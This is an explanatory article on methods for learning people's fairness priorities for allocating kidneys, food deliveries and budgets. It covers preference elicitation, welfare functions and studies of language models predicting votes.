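The average loss is how much worse the learned rule's choices are, judged by the person's own weights, as a percentage of the difference between the best and worst available candidates. The worst-case loss is the biggest mistake the rule could make on any set of candidates, as a percentage of the biggest possible difference.

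The estimated weights were off by 14% to 24% of the maximum possible error, but the average loss stayed small because moderate errors in the weights rarely change which of five random candidates comes first. This is more reassuring for a charity that makes thousands of small deliveries than for kidney allocation, where a single bad decision can take years off a patient's life.

Favouring people like oneself does the most harm because the errors tend to go in the same direction. The estimated weights tilted towards the person's own features in 35 of the 40 simulations. If most respondents to a kidney survey were young and healthy and favoured similar people whenever they were undecided, pooling their answers would not remove the bias.

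### Letting people say that they are undecided

Flanigan and Si then let the imaginary people report conflict and indifference, and gave the software a model that could use these reports. With both thresholds at 0.4, the results were:

| Method | Error in weights after 100 questions (maximum 2) | Average loss after 25 questions |
|---|---|---|
| Software uses reports of indecision | 0.014 | 0.03% |
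| Forced answers that follow the Bradley-Terry model | 0.16 | 1.2% |
| Software discards undecided answers | 0.34 | 1.8% |

Twenty-five questions is realistic for a survey, as Freedman and colleagues asked 28. The middle row is a demanding benchmark because it assumes that people resolve every conflict exactly as the software predicts.

An extra answer helps because it divides the range of possible weights into three parts instead of two. Suppose patient A is better by 0.6 on years gained, patient B is better by 0.4 on dependents, and a person divides a total weight of 1 between the two features. If we ignore random errors, a forced choice of A shows only that the weight on years is above 0.4. If people can also report conflict, with the same conflict threshold of 0.4, "A" means a weight above 0.61, "B" means one below 0.22, and "undecided" means one in between.

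A single "undecided" option worked almost as well as separate options for conflict and indifference, so a survey would need only one extra option. The software also learned nearly as fast when it had to estimate each person's thresholds. It did worse than with idealised forced answers only at the highest thresholds, where people were undecided about almost everything.

These gains are probably too optimistic. Flanigan and Si acknowledge that real people might press "undecided" to avoid the effort of deciding, and that the advantage may shrink if the software can't choose its questions. Their simulation also adds random errors to every report except indifference, which simulated people report exactly when their reasons fall below the threshold. Software that knows the threshold can therefore treat a report of indifference as exact, but it can never do so with real people.

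Real people may also be undecided for reasons that the software does not account for. In a second study, McElfresh and colleagues gave 132 people 40 comparisons each with a coin-flip option, and another 132 people the same comparisons without one. They fitted several models to each person's answers. Of the 106 people who flipped a coin at least once, only 29 were best described by a model in which people do so when the patients are nearly equal. Another 22 were best described by a model in which people do so when both patients seem very deserving. A neural network, which does not specify a reason, fit best for 30. These counts are rough because each model was fitted to only 20 of a person's answers and tested on the other 20, but they suggest that people choose the coin flip for different reasons.

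McElfresh and colleagues also report, on weaker evidence, that their indecision models fit forced answers better than the standard model does. Two of their models fit equally well, even though one assumes that people hesitate when patients are similar and the other assumes that they hesitate when patients are very different. In both models, a difference in scores affects answers twice as strongly as it would in the standard model with the same weights. Since the fitting procedure capped the weights, this stronger effect may explain the better fit.

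### Do people give the same answer twice?

Surveys usually ask each question once and take the answer as the person's view. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, tested this assumption by repeating questions about who should get a kidney, in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Each session had 60 comparisons, including six that appeared every time, with the patients and their features reordered so that people would be less likely to recognise the questions. The researchers analysed answers from 19 people in a first study and 52 in a second, excluding anyone who had answered fewer than half of the questions.

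In the second study, the patients differed in years of life gained, elderly dependents, time on the waiting list, working hours after the transplant, and weight. The six questions came up twice per session, so each person answered them up to 20 times. Three were easy, and over 99% of all answers to them favoured the same patient. The other three were hard. One compared a patient who would gain 10 years, had an elderly dependent and had waited five years with a patient who would gain 20, had no dependents and had waited three.

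Boerstler and colleagues measure stability as the share of a person's answers that match that person's more frequent choice. Stability averaged over 99% for the easy questions and 86% to 88% for the hard ones. In the first study, it was between 90% and 95% for the three questions meant to be hard. The abstract says that people changed 10% to 18% of their answers to controversial questions, but the averages for individual questions imply at most about 14%.

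This measure overstates how consistent people are, because someone who tossed a coin every time would still score about 60%. In the second study, two answers from the same person to the same hard question would differ roughly one time in five. Only five of the 52 people gave the same answer every time to each of the six questions.

The best predictor of unstable answers was how close the patients' scores were under the weights estimated for that person. The number of features on which the patients differed explained little. In one of the easy questions they differed on all five, and people still gave the same answer 99% of the time. Carelessness doesn't seem to be the main cause either, because on the hard questions people took longer over answers that went against their usual choice. On one question, for example, they took 13.7 seconds on average, compared with 9.1 for their usual choice.

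The Bradley-Terry model already predicts this pattern of unstable answers, since it makes close choices nearly random. It would be a bigger problem if people's weights changed from day to day. To test this, Boerstler and colleagues fitted a separate model to each session and compared the models' predictions for all possible pairs of patients. In the second study, two models of the same person agreed on 80% of pairs on average, while models fitted to answers from a fixed rule applied without error agreed on 89%. The researchers conclude that people change how they decide between sessions. But a person with constant weights who sometimes makes mistakes would also fall short of 89%.

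Models of different people agreed on 73% of pairs, so people seem to agree with themselves only slightly more than with strangers. This comparison may understate how much people agree with themselves, because the models of different people used answers from all their sessions, up to 600 each, while the models of the same person used at most 60. With so few answers, two models will disagree more even if the person hasn't changed.

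Combining many people's answers removes some of the instability. On the question about the patients who would gain 10 and 20 years, 52.9% of all answers favoured the first patient. If each of the 52 people had answered only once, their wavering alone would have put the second patient ahead about a quarter of the time. With 1,000 people who wavered as much, that would happen less than 1% of the time if they wavered independently. They might not, because a news story about a particular kind of patient could sway many of them at once.

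Models of individual people also look accurate even though those people's answers are unstable. In *Towards Stable Preferences for Stakeholder-aligned Machine Learning*, Sheraz, Skorburg and colleagues (2024) used data from the same Duke University survey project and predicted about 90% of each person's choices. Most of the patient pairs were random, and many were probably easy to choose between. Giving group models information about how stable each person's answers were raised accuracy by at most 0.2 percentage points with some methods and lowered it by up to 0.7 with others.

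Boerstler and colleagues point out that the questions with the least stable answers are also the most informative, because they show where a person's preference switches from one patient to the other. They recommend repeating difficult questions on different days before using the answers for something as serious as kidney allocation. An unstable answer might mean that the person is indifferent, but the choice still matters to the two patients. The participants were few, mostly in the United States, and had nothing at stake, so doctors' or patients' answers might be more or less stable.

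### How people reach an answer

A model can predict most of a person's choices and still misrepresent their reasoning. The participant who expected to sleep badly said that ten years would be "the difference between leaving a child and leaving a young adult". For this participant, ten years matter more when the patient has a child. A scoring rule that adds separate points for years and for dependents gives ten years the same value whether or not the patient has a child. Designers can add a weight for each pair of features, but five features make ten pairs, and few people will answer enough questions to estimate all the weights.

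Keswani has also worked with Cyrus Cousins and colleagues on models that follow people's thinking more closely. Flanigan and Si place this work among several attempts to replace simple weighted sums, for example with rules that first process each feature and then compare the results. Somebody might ignore drinking below a certain level, or treat two dependents the same as three. Such models could explain more of people's choices in single cases, but they still start from features of the candidates the respondent sees, so they can't recover a concern about shares or equal treatment that the question leaves out.

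### When comparisons are good enough

People can answer pairwise comparisons quickly. In the two studies by Boerstler and colleagues, the median time to answer a repeated question was five or six seconds. Flanigan and Si also want to keep using comparisons. They prove that if all of a person's priorities are separable and the person is never in conflict or indifferent, their detailed model makes the same predictions as the standard one, and both lead to the same best rule. Under these conditions, the standard method loses nothing by asking about one case at a time.

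This defence works best when a decision depends on facts about the candidates and most choices are clear. Comparisons can show that people prefer a patient who would gain 20 years to an otherwise identical one who would gain five, but they are a poor way to find out how kidneys should be divided between age groups.

Designers can extend the method by including some of the history in each question. In the food study, the questions included the donations each organisation had recently received, so an egalitarian could favour whichever one had been neglected. A participant who wants half of all food to go to poor neighbourhoods would also need to know how much those neighbourhoods had received so far.

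Flanigan and Si suggest first asking people to describe their priorities in words. Software would turn each priority into a formula and use the formulas to interpret the comparisons. In the example with the 55% target, it would treat two answers in favour of shelter A as a slight preference and give each shelter one delivery. They have not tested this on people, and turning priorities into formulas is difficult because even the person who says "a fair share" may not know which formula they mean. The method also can't help when a priority cancels out of every comparison, as it did for the egalitarian with two equal shelters. To learn how much weight she puts on equality, researchers would have to show her whole allocations.

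## Can a fairness objective for whole allocations be learned?

Researchers can learn about an inseparable priority such as equality by asking about whole allocations. They could ask the egalitarian in the earlier example whether she would rather send both deliveries to shelter A or one to each shelter, and her answer would show whether she values equality. They then look for the social welfare function her choices imply, which is a formula that rates a whole allocation based on the benefit each person gets. A computer can then search for the allocation with the highest rating.

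### One number for how much inequality matters

A common choice of formula is the power mean. For n people with benefits u₁ to uₙ, it is

M = ((u₁^p + … + uₙ^p) / n)^(1/p)

The exponent p determines how much the formula favours people who have less. At p = 1 it gives the ordinary average. As p approaches 0 it becomes the geometric mean, which multiplies the n benefits together and takes the nth root. As p falls towards minus infinity, only the worst-off person's benefit counts. Values above 1 favour people who have more. *Optimal Voting* (2026) includes the extreme case, where only the best-off person counts, but describes it as largely representing unfairness.

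Suppose a person must choose between two allocations for two people, one with benefits of 9 and 1 and the other with 4 and 4. The power mean of (4, 4) is always 4, while that of (9, 1) depends on p:

| p | Power mean of (9, 1) | Preferred allocation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | (9, 1) |
| 0.5 | 4 | Tie |
| 0 | 3 | (4, 4) |
| −1 | 1.8 | (4, 4) |
| Towards minus infinity | Towards 1 | (4, 4) |

Somebody who chooses (4, 4) therefore has a p below 0.5. The next question could offer (9, 1) against (3, 3), which tie at p = 0. If the person chooses (9, 1), their p lies between 0 and 0.5. A third question, offering (9, 1) against (3.5, 3.5), would divide that range at about 0.26. The choice of questions matters. Comparing (9, 4) with (4, 4) would reveal almost nothing about p, because (9, 4) scores higher at every finite p.

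With more than two people, one answer can leave two separate ranges of possible values for p. The allocations (9, 2, 2) and (6, 6, 1) have the same total, 13, and the same product, 36, so they tie at both p = 1 and p = 0. Between those values the formula ranks (6, 6, 1) higher, and outside them it ranks (9, 2, 2) higher. Someone who chooses (9, 2, 2) might want to protect the worst-off person, who gets 2 instead of 1, or might want somebody to get 9. Their answer to the earlier question about (9, 1) and (4, 4) would show which.

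The formula can also give people different weights, so choosing (4, 4) over (9, 1) doesn't necessarily show a dislike of inequality. A planner who maximizes the weighted total would make the same choice if the second person had more than 62.5% of the weight. Researchers can tell the two motives apart by swapping the benefits. The planner who favors the second person would choose (1, 9) over (4, 4), while one who dislikes inequality and weighs both people equally would still choose (4, 4).

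### Learning from a planner's decisions

Pardeshi, Procaccia and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Social Welfare Functions*, studied how much data this kind of inference needs. They had in mind a planner whose past decisions may reflect an unstated view of fairness, such as a health official who opened and closed schools during the Covid-19 pandemic. They chose power means because these are the only formulas that meet a set of reasonable conditions. One condition is that multiplying everybody's benefits by the same number should not change which allocation is better.

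The researchers assume they know how much each affected person benefits from each option. The planner either gives every option a numerical rating or chooses between pairs of options. Choices are easier to obtain because records may already contain them.

Learning is possible because p is a single number. As p changes, the formula's ranking of two allocations can switch fewer than 2n times, where n is the number of people affected. Ten comparisons of allocations among 20 people therefore divide the possible values of p into at most 391 ranges, each of which produces one pattern of ten answers. Ten yes-or-no answers can form 1,024 patterns, so most patterns don't fit any value of p, and a p that fits a long record of decisions is unlikely to do so by luck. The number of comparisons researchers need grows with the logarithm of n if they know each person's weight, and slightly faster than n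 if they must learn the weights too.

These results describe how the need for data grows, but they are a poor guide to how many questions to ask. For 18 people with known weights, the bound requires about four million comparisons to guarantee, with 95% confidence, that the learned formula's error rate is within 10 percentage points of the best possible. Worst-case bounds like this are usually very loose. The guarantee also covers only predictions about new pairs of the same kind as those in the data, so the estimated p could still be far from the planner's.

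Pardeshi and colleagues consider two kinds of mistake. In one model, the planner gives the wrong answer with the same probability every time. If that probability is ρ, the amount of data needed grows in proportion to 1/(1 − 2ρ)², so it is four times as large when a quarter of the answers are wrong and 25 times as large when 40% are. In the other, more realistic model, mistakes are more common when the options are close. The probability of choosing allocation A over B is

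P = M_A^τ / (M_A^τ + M_B^τ)

where τ (tau) measures how consistently the planner answers. This is a Bradley-Terry model with M^τ as the score. For a planner with p = 0, (9, 1) is worth 3 and (4, 4) is worth 4. The planner chooses (4, 4) 57% of the time if τ is 1 and 95% of the time if it is 10. The software estimates τ together with p and the weights.

The researchers tested the method on computer-generated data and on the models of 18 participants in the food study. In both cases they simulated the planner by choosing a p and a set of weights, then checked whether the software could recover them. In one test on generated data, only 71% of the training answers were correct on average, but when the software was given the weights, the formula it learned was right on more than 93% of new pairs. In the food data, predictions were nearly as good as the true formula's when there were many answers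 and little noise.

The estimates of p itself were less reliable, especially when the true value was negative. Pardeshi and colleagues suggest that changes in p matter less when p is negative, and the two-person example is consistent with this. Moving p from 1 to 0 lowers the value of (9, 1) from 5 to 3, but moving it from −2 to −3 lowers it only from 1.41 to 1.26. To distinguish −2 from −3, researchers would have to ask people to choose between (9, 1) and an equal split that gives each person between 1.26 and 1.41.

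The food test shows that the calculation works, but it isn't evidence about anybody's view of fairness, because no real planner took part. Each option was a single delivery, and the "benefits" were the scores that models of the donors, volunteers and other participants gave to an organisation. The worst-off person in this test is therefore the participant who most dislikes the choice, rather than a hungry client. Capturing a view about how food should be shared over a year would require measuring benefits as each recipient's total for the year.

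### From a learned exponent to an allocation

Once researchers have an estimate of p, the software has to find the best allocation that is actually possible. Suppose a charity has four deliveries for two shelters. Each delivery provides 3 units of benefit at shelter A but only 1 at shelter B, where much of the food arrives spoiled. The best allocation depends on p as follows:

| p | Deliveries to A / B | Benefit at A / B |
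|---|---|---|
| Above 0.69 | 4 / 0 | 12 / 0 |
| 0.33 to 0.69 | 3 / 1 | 9 / 1 |
| −1 to 0.33 | 2 / 2 | 6 / 2 |
| Below −1 | 1 / 3 | 3 / 3 |

Estimating p as 0.4 instead of 0.3 would halve shelter B's benefit. Pardeshi and colleagues' software tried values of p in steps of 0.1 in their food test, so 0.3 and 0.4 would be neighbouring candidates. But any p between −1 and 0.33 gives the same allocation, so a large error can be harmless. A designer can check whether an error would matter by solving the problem for every p that fits the answers reasonably well. If the allocation changes among those values, the designer should ask more questions near the value where it changes.

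The jumps occur because the charity can't split a delivery. If it could, raising p from 0.30 to 0.35 would increase shelter A's share only from 2.46 to 2.57 deliveries. Capacity limits can make p matter less. If shelter A has room for only two deliveries, the charity should send two to each shelter for any p above −1.

With hundreds of recipients, the software can't list every allocation. At p = 1 it can use an integer program like the one for kidney exchange, because the objective is a plain sum. To help the worst-off person, it can maximise a number t while requiring that everybody's benefit is at least t. Other values of p make the objective nonlinear, which usually makes it harder to optimise when goods are indivisible.

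Deliveries also arrive one at a time, so the software has to work with running totals. Suppose p is 0 and shelters A and B have received benefits of 6 and 1 so far. Sending the next delivery to A would give totals of 9 and 1, with a product of 9, while sending it to B would give 6 and 2, with a product of 12, so B should get it. If the totals had been 3 and 3, A should have got it, because the products would have been 18 for A and 12 for B. Under a fixed objective for whole allocations, which shelter should get a delivery therefore depends on how much each has already benefited.

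### When priorities depend on who was served before

The view itself may also change with circumstances. *Local Justice and Machine Learning* (Chen, Williams and colleagues, 2023) cites the Memorial Medical Center in New Orleans, where staff could not evacuate every patient after a storm. Over several days, the staff moved from favouring the most vulnerable patients to trying to do the most good overall.

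The researchers propose a formula in which a group's priority can disappear once enough of its members have received the resource:

R = Σ w_i · min(x_i, c_i)

Here x_i is the share of group i that has received it, w_i is the group's weight, and c_i is the share that a person considers sufficient. Suppose somebody gives caregivers a weight of 0.5 and a threshold of 30%, and elderly people a weight of 0.4 and a threshold of 60%. Until 30% of the caregivers have been cured, curing another 1% of them is worth more than curing another 1% of the elderly. After that, curing more caregivers adds nothing, so the elderly come first.

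Chen and colleagues tested this on 33 people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, who imagined a deadly epidemic with a limited monthly supply of a cure. Six overlapping groups could receive priority: elderly people, medically vulnerable people, caregivers, people who followed public health advice, military personnel, and essential workers. Each participant answered 20 questions, each of which described the current state of the epidemic and two plans for which groups would get the next three batches of the cure. Participants saw how many members of every group would be cured, die, or remain at risk under each plan, then chose the more acceptable plan and explained why.

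Software estimated each person's weights and thresholds with the Bradley-Terry model and chose questions that would be informative given the earlier answers. In simulations, the estimates were reasonably accurate after 20 questions and kept improving until about 40.

On average, caregivers had the highest priority when few people had been cured. As more people were cured, the elderly and those who had followed health advice became more important. Military personnel started slightly ahead of medically vulnerable people and essential workers, but fell to last place. Individuals differed widely, and their estimated priorities broadly matched their written explanations. One participant, for example, objected to giving scarce medicine to people with fewer years left to live.

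Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the sample was too small to establish statistical significance. They also point out that further cures benefited a group less as more of its members were cured, which fits intuition. But their formula allows no other pattern, since each group's contribution rises in a straight line and then stays flat. The evidence would be stronger if the formula predicted new answers better than one with fixed priorities. The weights also apply to shares of a group, so with equal weights, a cure counts twice as much in a group half the size, which a participant who thinks in numbers of lives may not have intended.

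### Letting recipients influence the objective

Pardeshi and colleagues learn the view of a single planner, but people who vote on an allocation rule will have different values of p. A designer can't average these values, because one voter who cares only about the worst off has a p of minus infinity, which would make the average minus infinity too. The median avoids this problem, though it ignores how far the minority's views are from it.

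*Participatory Objective Design via Preference Elicitation* (Shirali, Finocchiaro and Abebe, 2024) lets each person's view change the objective directly. Usually, recipients report only how much they value each item, and the designer maximises the total value. In this framework, recipients also report how much weight they put on other objectives, such as reducing inequality. The designer chooses from the same possible allocations, but maximises the sum of everyone's ratings of the whole outcome, including its inequality.

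Their main example uses Fehr and Schmidt's formula, so each person reports how much they dislike being behind (α) and being ahead (β). Suppose Ann values two items at 10 each, and Ben values them at 8 and 6. The usual method gives Ann both, for a total value of 20. If Ann's β and Ben's α are both 0.1, the new objective subtracts 0.2 for every unit by which Ann is ahead. Giving Ann both items is then worth 20 − 0.2 × 20 = 16, while giving Ben the item he values at 8 is worth 18 − 0.2 × 2 = 17.6. Ben therefore gets that item, and Ann keeps the other because giving Ben both would lower the total value too much.

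The change loses 2 of 20 units by the original measure. Shirali and colleagues prove that the relative loss grows at most in proportion to people's aversion to inequality and does not depend on the number of people. They contrast this with strict requirements such as envy-freeness, under which nobody may prefer another person's share to their own. Enforcing such requirements can lose nearly all of the possible total as the number of people grows. The gain from the change by the new measure can be many times larger than its loss by the original one.

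One person can lose much more. Suppose Ann values a divisible resource at 10 and Ben values it at 9.9. The usual method gives Ann everything. If the penalty for inequality is just over 0.005 per unit, the new method gives each of them about half, for a benefit of about 4.97 each. The total value hardly changes, but Ann loses about half of her benefit. With n people, the best-off person's benefit can fall to nearly 1/n of what it was, even if everyone's aversion to inequality is small. That may be what a fair rule should do, since Ann had everything only because she valued it 1% more. But it also means that a tiny error in the reported weights can decide who gets half the resource.

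People also have reasons to misreport their weights. If Ben in the example with two items claims an α of 0.2 instead of 0.1, the method gives him an eighth of Ann's remaining item, which raises his benefit from 8 to 8.75. Shirali and colleagues discuss charging people for the losses they cause others, which makes honesty the best strategy, and a form of auction that limits the incentive to lie. But a food charity can't charge its recipients, and US law forbids the sale of organs.

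The framework is theoretical, and the researchers did not test it on people. It gives recipients a say over the objective, but the designer still decides which objectives they choose from and how to combine their views. Using α means that, other things being equal, the people who most resent being behind receive more.

### Measuring benefit on a common scale

All these methods depend on comparing one person's benefit with another's. *Can an AI Agent Safely Run a Government?* (2024) lists which objectives remain possible under different assumptions, if the objective must treat everybody alike and meet conditions like Arrow's:

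| What researchers can compare between people | Possible objectives |
|---|---|
| Nothing | None |
| Gains, but not levels | Total benefit |
| Levels, but not gains | Benefit of the worst-off or best-off person |
| Both | Any of those three |
| Both, with a meaningful zero | Any power mean |

Learning p therefore requires the strongest assumption in the table. If researchers use the wrong unit for one person, the conclusion can reverse. Suppose they should have multiplied the second person's benefits by four, so that the choice was between (9, 4) and (4, 16). The ordinary average is higher for (9, 1) than for (4, 4), but lower for (9, 4) than for (4, 16). The geometric mean would still rank the two options in the same order, because changing one person's unit multiplies its value for every allocation by the same number.

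An error in the zero point affects the geometric mean as well. If both people already had 1 unit of benefit that the researchers left out, the choice was actually between (10, 2) and (5, 5). Choosing the equal option then shows that p is below about 0.35, rather than below 0.5.

The zero point is arbitrary for scores learned from pairwise comparisons, such as those in the food data, since adding 100 to every score doesn't change the choices the model predicts. This is a serious problem because the estimate of p partly depends on where the researcher puts zero. Meals and years of life are safer to use because they have a natural unit and zero, although a meal does more good for someone who hasn't eaten all day.

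### What a few answers per person can reveal

Researchers often learn how much people benefit from different options by asking them. A designer who cares about inequality needs to know more than the average benefit. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries*, prove that one pairwise comparison per person can be enough to find the option with the highest average benefit, but not to learn how widely benefits vary between people.

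To see why, suppose two towns must each decide two issues, and each resident gains 1 unit from every decision they agree with. In Northtown, half the residents want "yes" on both issues and half want "no" on both. In Southtown, a quarter of the residents hold each of the four possible combinations of views. A survey that asks each resident about only one issue would show an even split on each issue in both towns. But in Northtown, deciding "yes" on one issue and "no" on the other gives everybody 1 unit, while deciding both the same way gives half the residents 2 units and the rest nothing. In Southtown, every combination of decisions leaves a quarter of the residents with nothing. A designer who wants to reduce inequality should choose a mixed result in Northtown, but can't learn this from the survey.

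The difference is obvious if each resident answers both questions. Ge and colleagues prove that the whole distribution of preferences can be recovered from two comparisons per person, or from one if people also say how strongly they prefer an option. The proof assumes that each person's benefit is a weighted sum of known features. It shows only what the answers could reveal in principle, so a real survey would need many respondents and probably more questions. Researchers would also have to keep each person's answers together instead of pooling everyone's.

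Without assumptions about the form of people's preferences, even average welfare is uncertain. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) points out that identical comparisons can come from populations with very different levels of welfare, since choices don't show how strongly people prefer one option to another. So no method can always find the best option, though some can limit how much welfare is lost.

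### Judging a whole allocation

Questions about whole allocations are also harder to answer. There are almost ten million ways to assign ten deliveries to five shelters. For a charity with 300 recipient organisations, each option would be a list of 300 numbers. Researchers can summarise the list, for example by giving the average and the smallest amount, but respondents may care more about the smallest amount if it is shown in bold. Chen and colleagues' participants saw results for only six groups, but still had to follow each through three phases.

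Recipients could instead react to an allocation after experiencing it. *Learning Fair Allocation of Indivisible Items from Limited Feedback* (Liu, Kempe and Micha, 2026) gives the example of research groups that share a laboratory. Each week, software proposes a timetable, and afterwards a group can complain that another group got better time slots. The software aims for a timetable in which any group that envies another would stop envying it if it ignored one of the other group's slots.

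Moving a slot from the envied group to the one that complained can lead to the same timetables over and over. The software therefore tracks all the values the groups might place on the slots, given their complaints so far. It picks a guess near the middle of these possibilities, finds a timetable that would be fair if the guess were right, and tries it. A complaint proves the guess wrong and rules out many similar ones. If the value of a set of slots is the sum of their separate values, the number of rounds needed grows only moderately with the number of groups and slots.

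If the software learns only that a timetable is unfair, and not who envies whom, the number of rounds it needs can grow exponentially with the number of groups. For a complicated allocation, one specific complaint therefore provides much more useful information than an overall verdict of "unfair".

In this procedure, each group only has to compare its own share with another's, so nobody has to judge the whole allocation. However, the designer chooses the standard of fairness in advance, so the software learns what people want to receive but not how they think the resource should be shared. The procedure may also stop at an unfair timetable if the groups with a reason to complain don't do so.

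## Can language models predict votes or judge fairness?

People have limited time to answer questions, especially difficult ones about whole allocations. A language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, might reduce this burden by predicting votes that people did not cast or by judging directly whether an allocation is fair. Researchers can check a predicted vote against the person's real one. Fairness judgements have no agreed right answer, so researchers usually test how closely the model's judgements match people's.

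### How a model fills in missing votes

The voter models in the food study needed a list of features for every option, but a language model can work from the text of a proposal. A researcher gives the model some proposals that a person supported and some that the person opposed, then asks whether the person would support a new one. The prediction is whichever answer the model gives the higher probability. If the researcher has none of the person's answers, the prompt can describe the person's age, education and politics instead. Researchers can also fine-tune a model by training it further on other people's recorded choices.

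### Two experiments from 2024

Gudiño, Grandi and Hidalgo (2024), in *Large Language Models (LLMs) as Agents for Augmented Democracy*, explored the idea that citizens could each train a software agent to vote on more questions than they have time for. During Brazil's 2022 presidential election, 267 volunteers made 8,719 pairwise comparisons among 67 policies from the two main candidates' programmes. The researchers fine-tuned six models on the choices of half the volunteers, then used them to predict the other half's choices from their demographics. Of the six, Llama-2 7B predicted 77% of choices correctly, GPT-3.5 Turbo 70%, and Mistral 7B and Falcon 7B 69% each.

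The models predicted votes more accurately in 21 of 24 comparisons than a benchmark that assumes left-wing voters always choose Lula's policies and conservatives always choose Bolsonaro's. This benchmark is harder to beat than a coin toss, which would be right half the time. However, all six models were less accurate for conservatives and centrists than for liberals, and for people without a college education than for those with one, even when the researchers balanced the training data.

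Gudiño and colleagues also estimated how often each policy won its comparisons across all 267 people. Win rates from a random 5% of participants explained only about 30% of the variation in the full group's win rates. Adding predictions of more participants' choices, from a model trained on that sample, raised this to about 75%. With a quarter of the participants, the gain was only 7 to 10 percentage points. The 5% sample is just 13 people, and each policy would appear in only about 13 of their comparisons. Win rates based on so few answers are very noisy, so simpler ways of smoothing them would probably help too.

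In *LLM Voting*, Yang, Dailisan and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 Turbo and Llama-2 70B imitate 180 students who had voted on how to spend 60,000 Swiss francs in Zurich. In the main version, each voter chose five of 24 projects. When the prompt described a student's interests, GPT-4's choices shared roughly two of the five projects with that student's, compared with one for random choices. Llama-2 did worse, and reversing the order of the project list almost completely changed its collective ranking.

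GPT-4 also took the descriptions too literally. Students gave nearly half of their votes to projects in their own district and favourite category, and GPT-4 gave them an even larger share. A designer who relied on its votes would overestimate how self-interested people are.

### What newer studies find

In more recent work, predictions of individual votes do not look much better. In *Generative AI voting* (2024), since revised to cover newer models such as DeepSeek R1, Majumdar, Elkind and Pournaras simulated voters in US national elections and in a 2023 participatory budget in Aarau, Switzerland. They measured how often the model's and the person's ballots agreed on pairs of options. Agreement averaged 84.5% in the US elections, where voters chose between two candidates. It was 28% in a survey before the Aarau vote and under 6% in the vote itself. An ordinary neural network trained on the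 same personal details did slightly better than the language models.

The predicted winning projects matched the actual winners much better than the predicted ballots matched the actual ballots. Agreement on winners averaged 69.9% under two proportional rules, the Method of Equal Shares and Phragmén's method, which was 31.6% higher than under a greedy rule that funds the most popular projects until the money runs out. Part of the gap arises because equal shares tends to fund a larger number of cheaper projects, which creates more matches. When the researchers compared equal numbers of winners, its advantage fell to 22.8%. Collective results can be accurate even when predictions of individual votes are poor, if the errors cancel out or a few projects are so popular that almost any set of ballots would elect them.

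Majumdar and colleagues report that AI ballots were most useful as substitutes for the ballots of people likely to abstain, such as those with poor digital skills or little trust in institutions. But they could only compare AI ballots with those of people who did vote, and voters may differ from abstainers with the same survey answers.

*Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) tested "twins", which are models given information about particular people. It found that they were barely better than an unadapted model at predicting whether a person agreed with a policy. They were somewhat better at sorting people by how receptive they would be.

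In *LLMs for Resource Allocation*, Damle and Faltings (2025) asked language models to choose which projects to fund in 24 small participatory budgets, each with about 75 voters. The models were Qwen2.5-72B and two versions of Llama 3.1 70B. They received the votes, a verbal description of the votes, or only the voters' age, sex and education. The benchmark was a short program that repeatedly adds the affordable project with the most benefit per dollar. On average, the models achieved 67% of the benchmark's total benefit with the votes, 70% with the descriptions and 68% with only the demographic data.

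Damle and Faltings see this as a sign that language models can infer what voters want, but the models may instead have used the votes badly. One of them stopped after spending $137,000 of a $500,000 budget. In a fifth of cases with the votes, the answer exceeded the budget or broke the required format. A model can also do fairly well without votes by choosing many cheap projects. The models' guesses at the most popular three quarters of the projects overlapped with the truth by 49% to 73%, which is not clearly more than two random selections of that size would overlap. Qwen, the strongest of the three, reached 90% of the benchmark with the votes and 82% without them, so votes did help a model that could handle the arithmetic.

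### Equal accuracy, different winners

A model's accuracy on individual votes does not show whether its predictions would elect the right option. Suppose 100 residents choose between a bus route and a library. All 40 who live on the outskirts want the bus, as do 15 of the 60 in the centre, so the bus wins 55 to 45. Two models each predict 90 of the 100 votes correctly.

| | Real votes | Model 1 | Model 2 |
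|---|---|---|---|
| Bus votes on the outskirts | 40 | 36 | 30 |
| Bus votes in the centre | 15 | 19 | 15 |
| Total for the bus | 55 | 55 | 45 |
| Accuracy on the outskirts | – | 90% | 75% |
| Accuracy in the centre | – | 90% | 100% |

Model 1 mislabels five bus supporters as library supporters and five library supporters as bus supporters, so its errors cancel out. Model 2's only errors are mislabeling ten residents of the outskirts as library supporters, and the library wins.

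Equal accuracy for both groups would not guarantee the right winner either. If a model mistook four bus votes on the outskirts and six in the centre for library votes, it would be 90% accurate for each group, but the library would still win the predicted vote by 55 to 45.

A model can also misstate total support without being biased against any group, and choosing the more accurate model can make the error in the total larger. Suppose 60% of people support a proposal, but a model can't tell which ones. It would be most accurate if it predicted "yes" for everyone, which would be right 60% of the time but put support at 100%. Predicting "yes" for a random 60% of people would preserve the total but be right only 52% of the time.

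Lequeu and colleagues examined this problem on platforms where people vote on one another's proposals. Their September 2026 study covers 14 consultations. Four of them are new datasets from the platform Make.org, with 89,497 participants, 1.24 million votes and 22 languages. The largest, about the future of Europe, had 54,421 participants and 4,366 proposals. The average participant voted on only 16 of those proposals, so if software filled in every missing vote, it would produce more than 99% of the total.

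The researchers set aside 15% of the votes for testing, used another 15% to tune the models, and trained the models on the rest. Some methods relied on people with similar voting records, and others on proposals with similar wording. Several learned a list of numbers for each person and proposal, and one treated the votes as a network. The researchers tried a small language model, Qwen3-8B, on only three of the smaller consultations, because the European one would have required about 250 million predictions.

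Their main measure of individual accuracy was balanced accuracy, the average of the share of supporting votes and the share of opposing votes that a model predicts correctly. They compared it with three measures of the collective result:

| Measure | What it checks | Best result |
|---|---|---|
| Approval rate hit ratio | How many proposals keep an approval rate within the 95% margin of error of the real votes | No method reached 95% in any consultation |
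| Consensus distortion | The largest gap between a group's real and predicted approval of a proposal | 21.7 percentage points on average |
| Community stability | Whether clusters of people who vote alike remain, with 100 for identical clusters | 22.9 on average |

Balanced accuracy explained only 5% of the variation in the hit ratio, 14% in community stability, and 13% in consensus distortion between political groups. The network method was the most accurate, but came fifth on two of the three collective measures and sixth on the third. A method that combines the wording of proposals with people's votes offered the best compromise. More votes per person improved accuracy and reduced consensus distortion but hardly affected the other two measures, so collecting a few more votes from everyone may not be enough.

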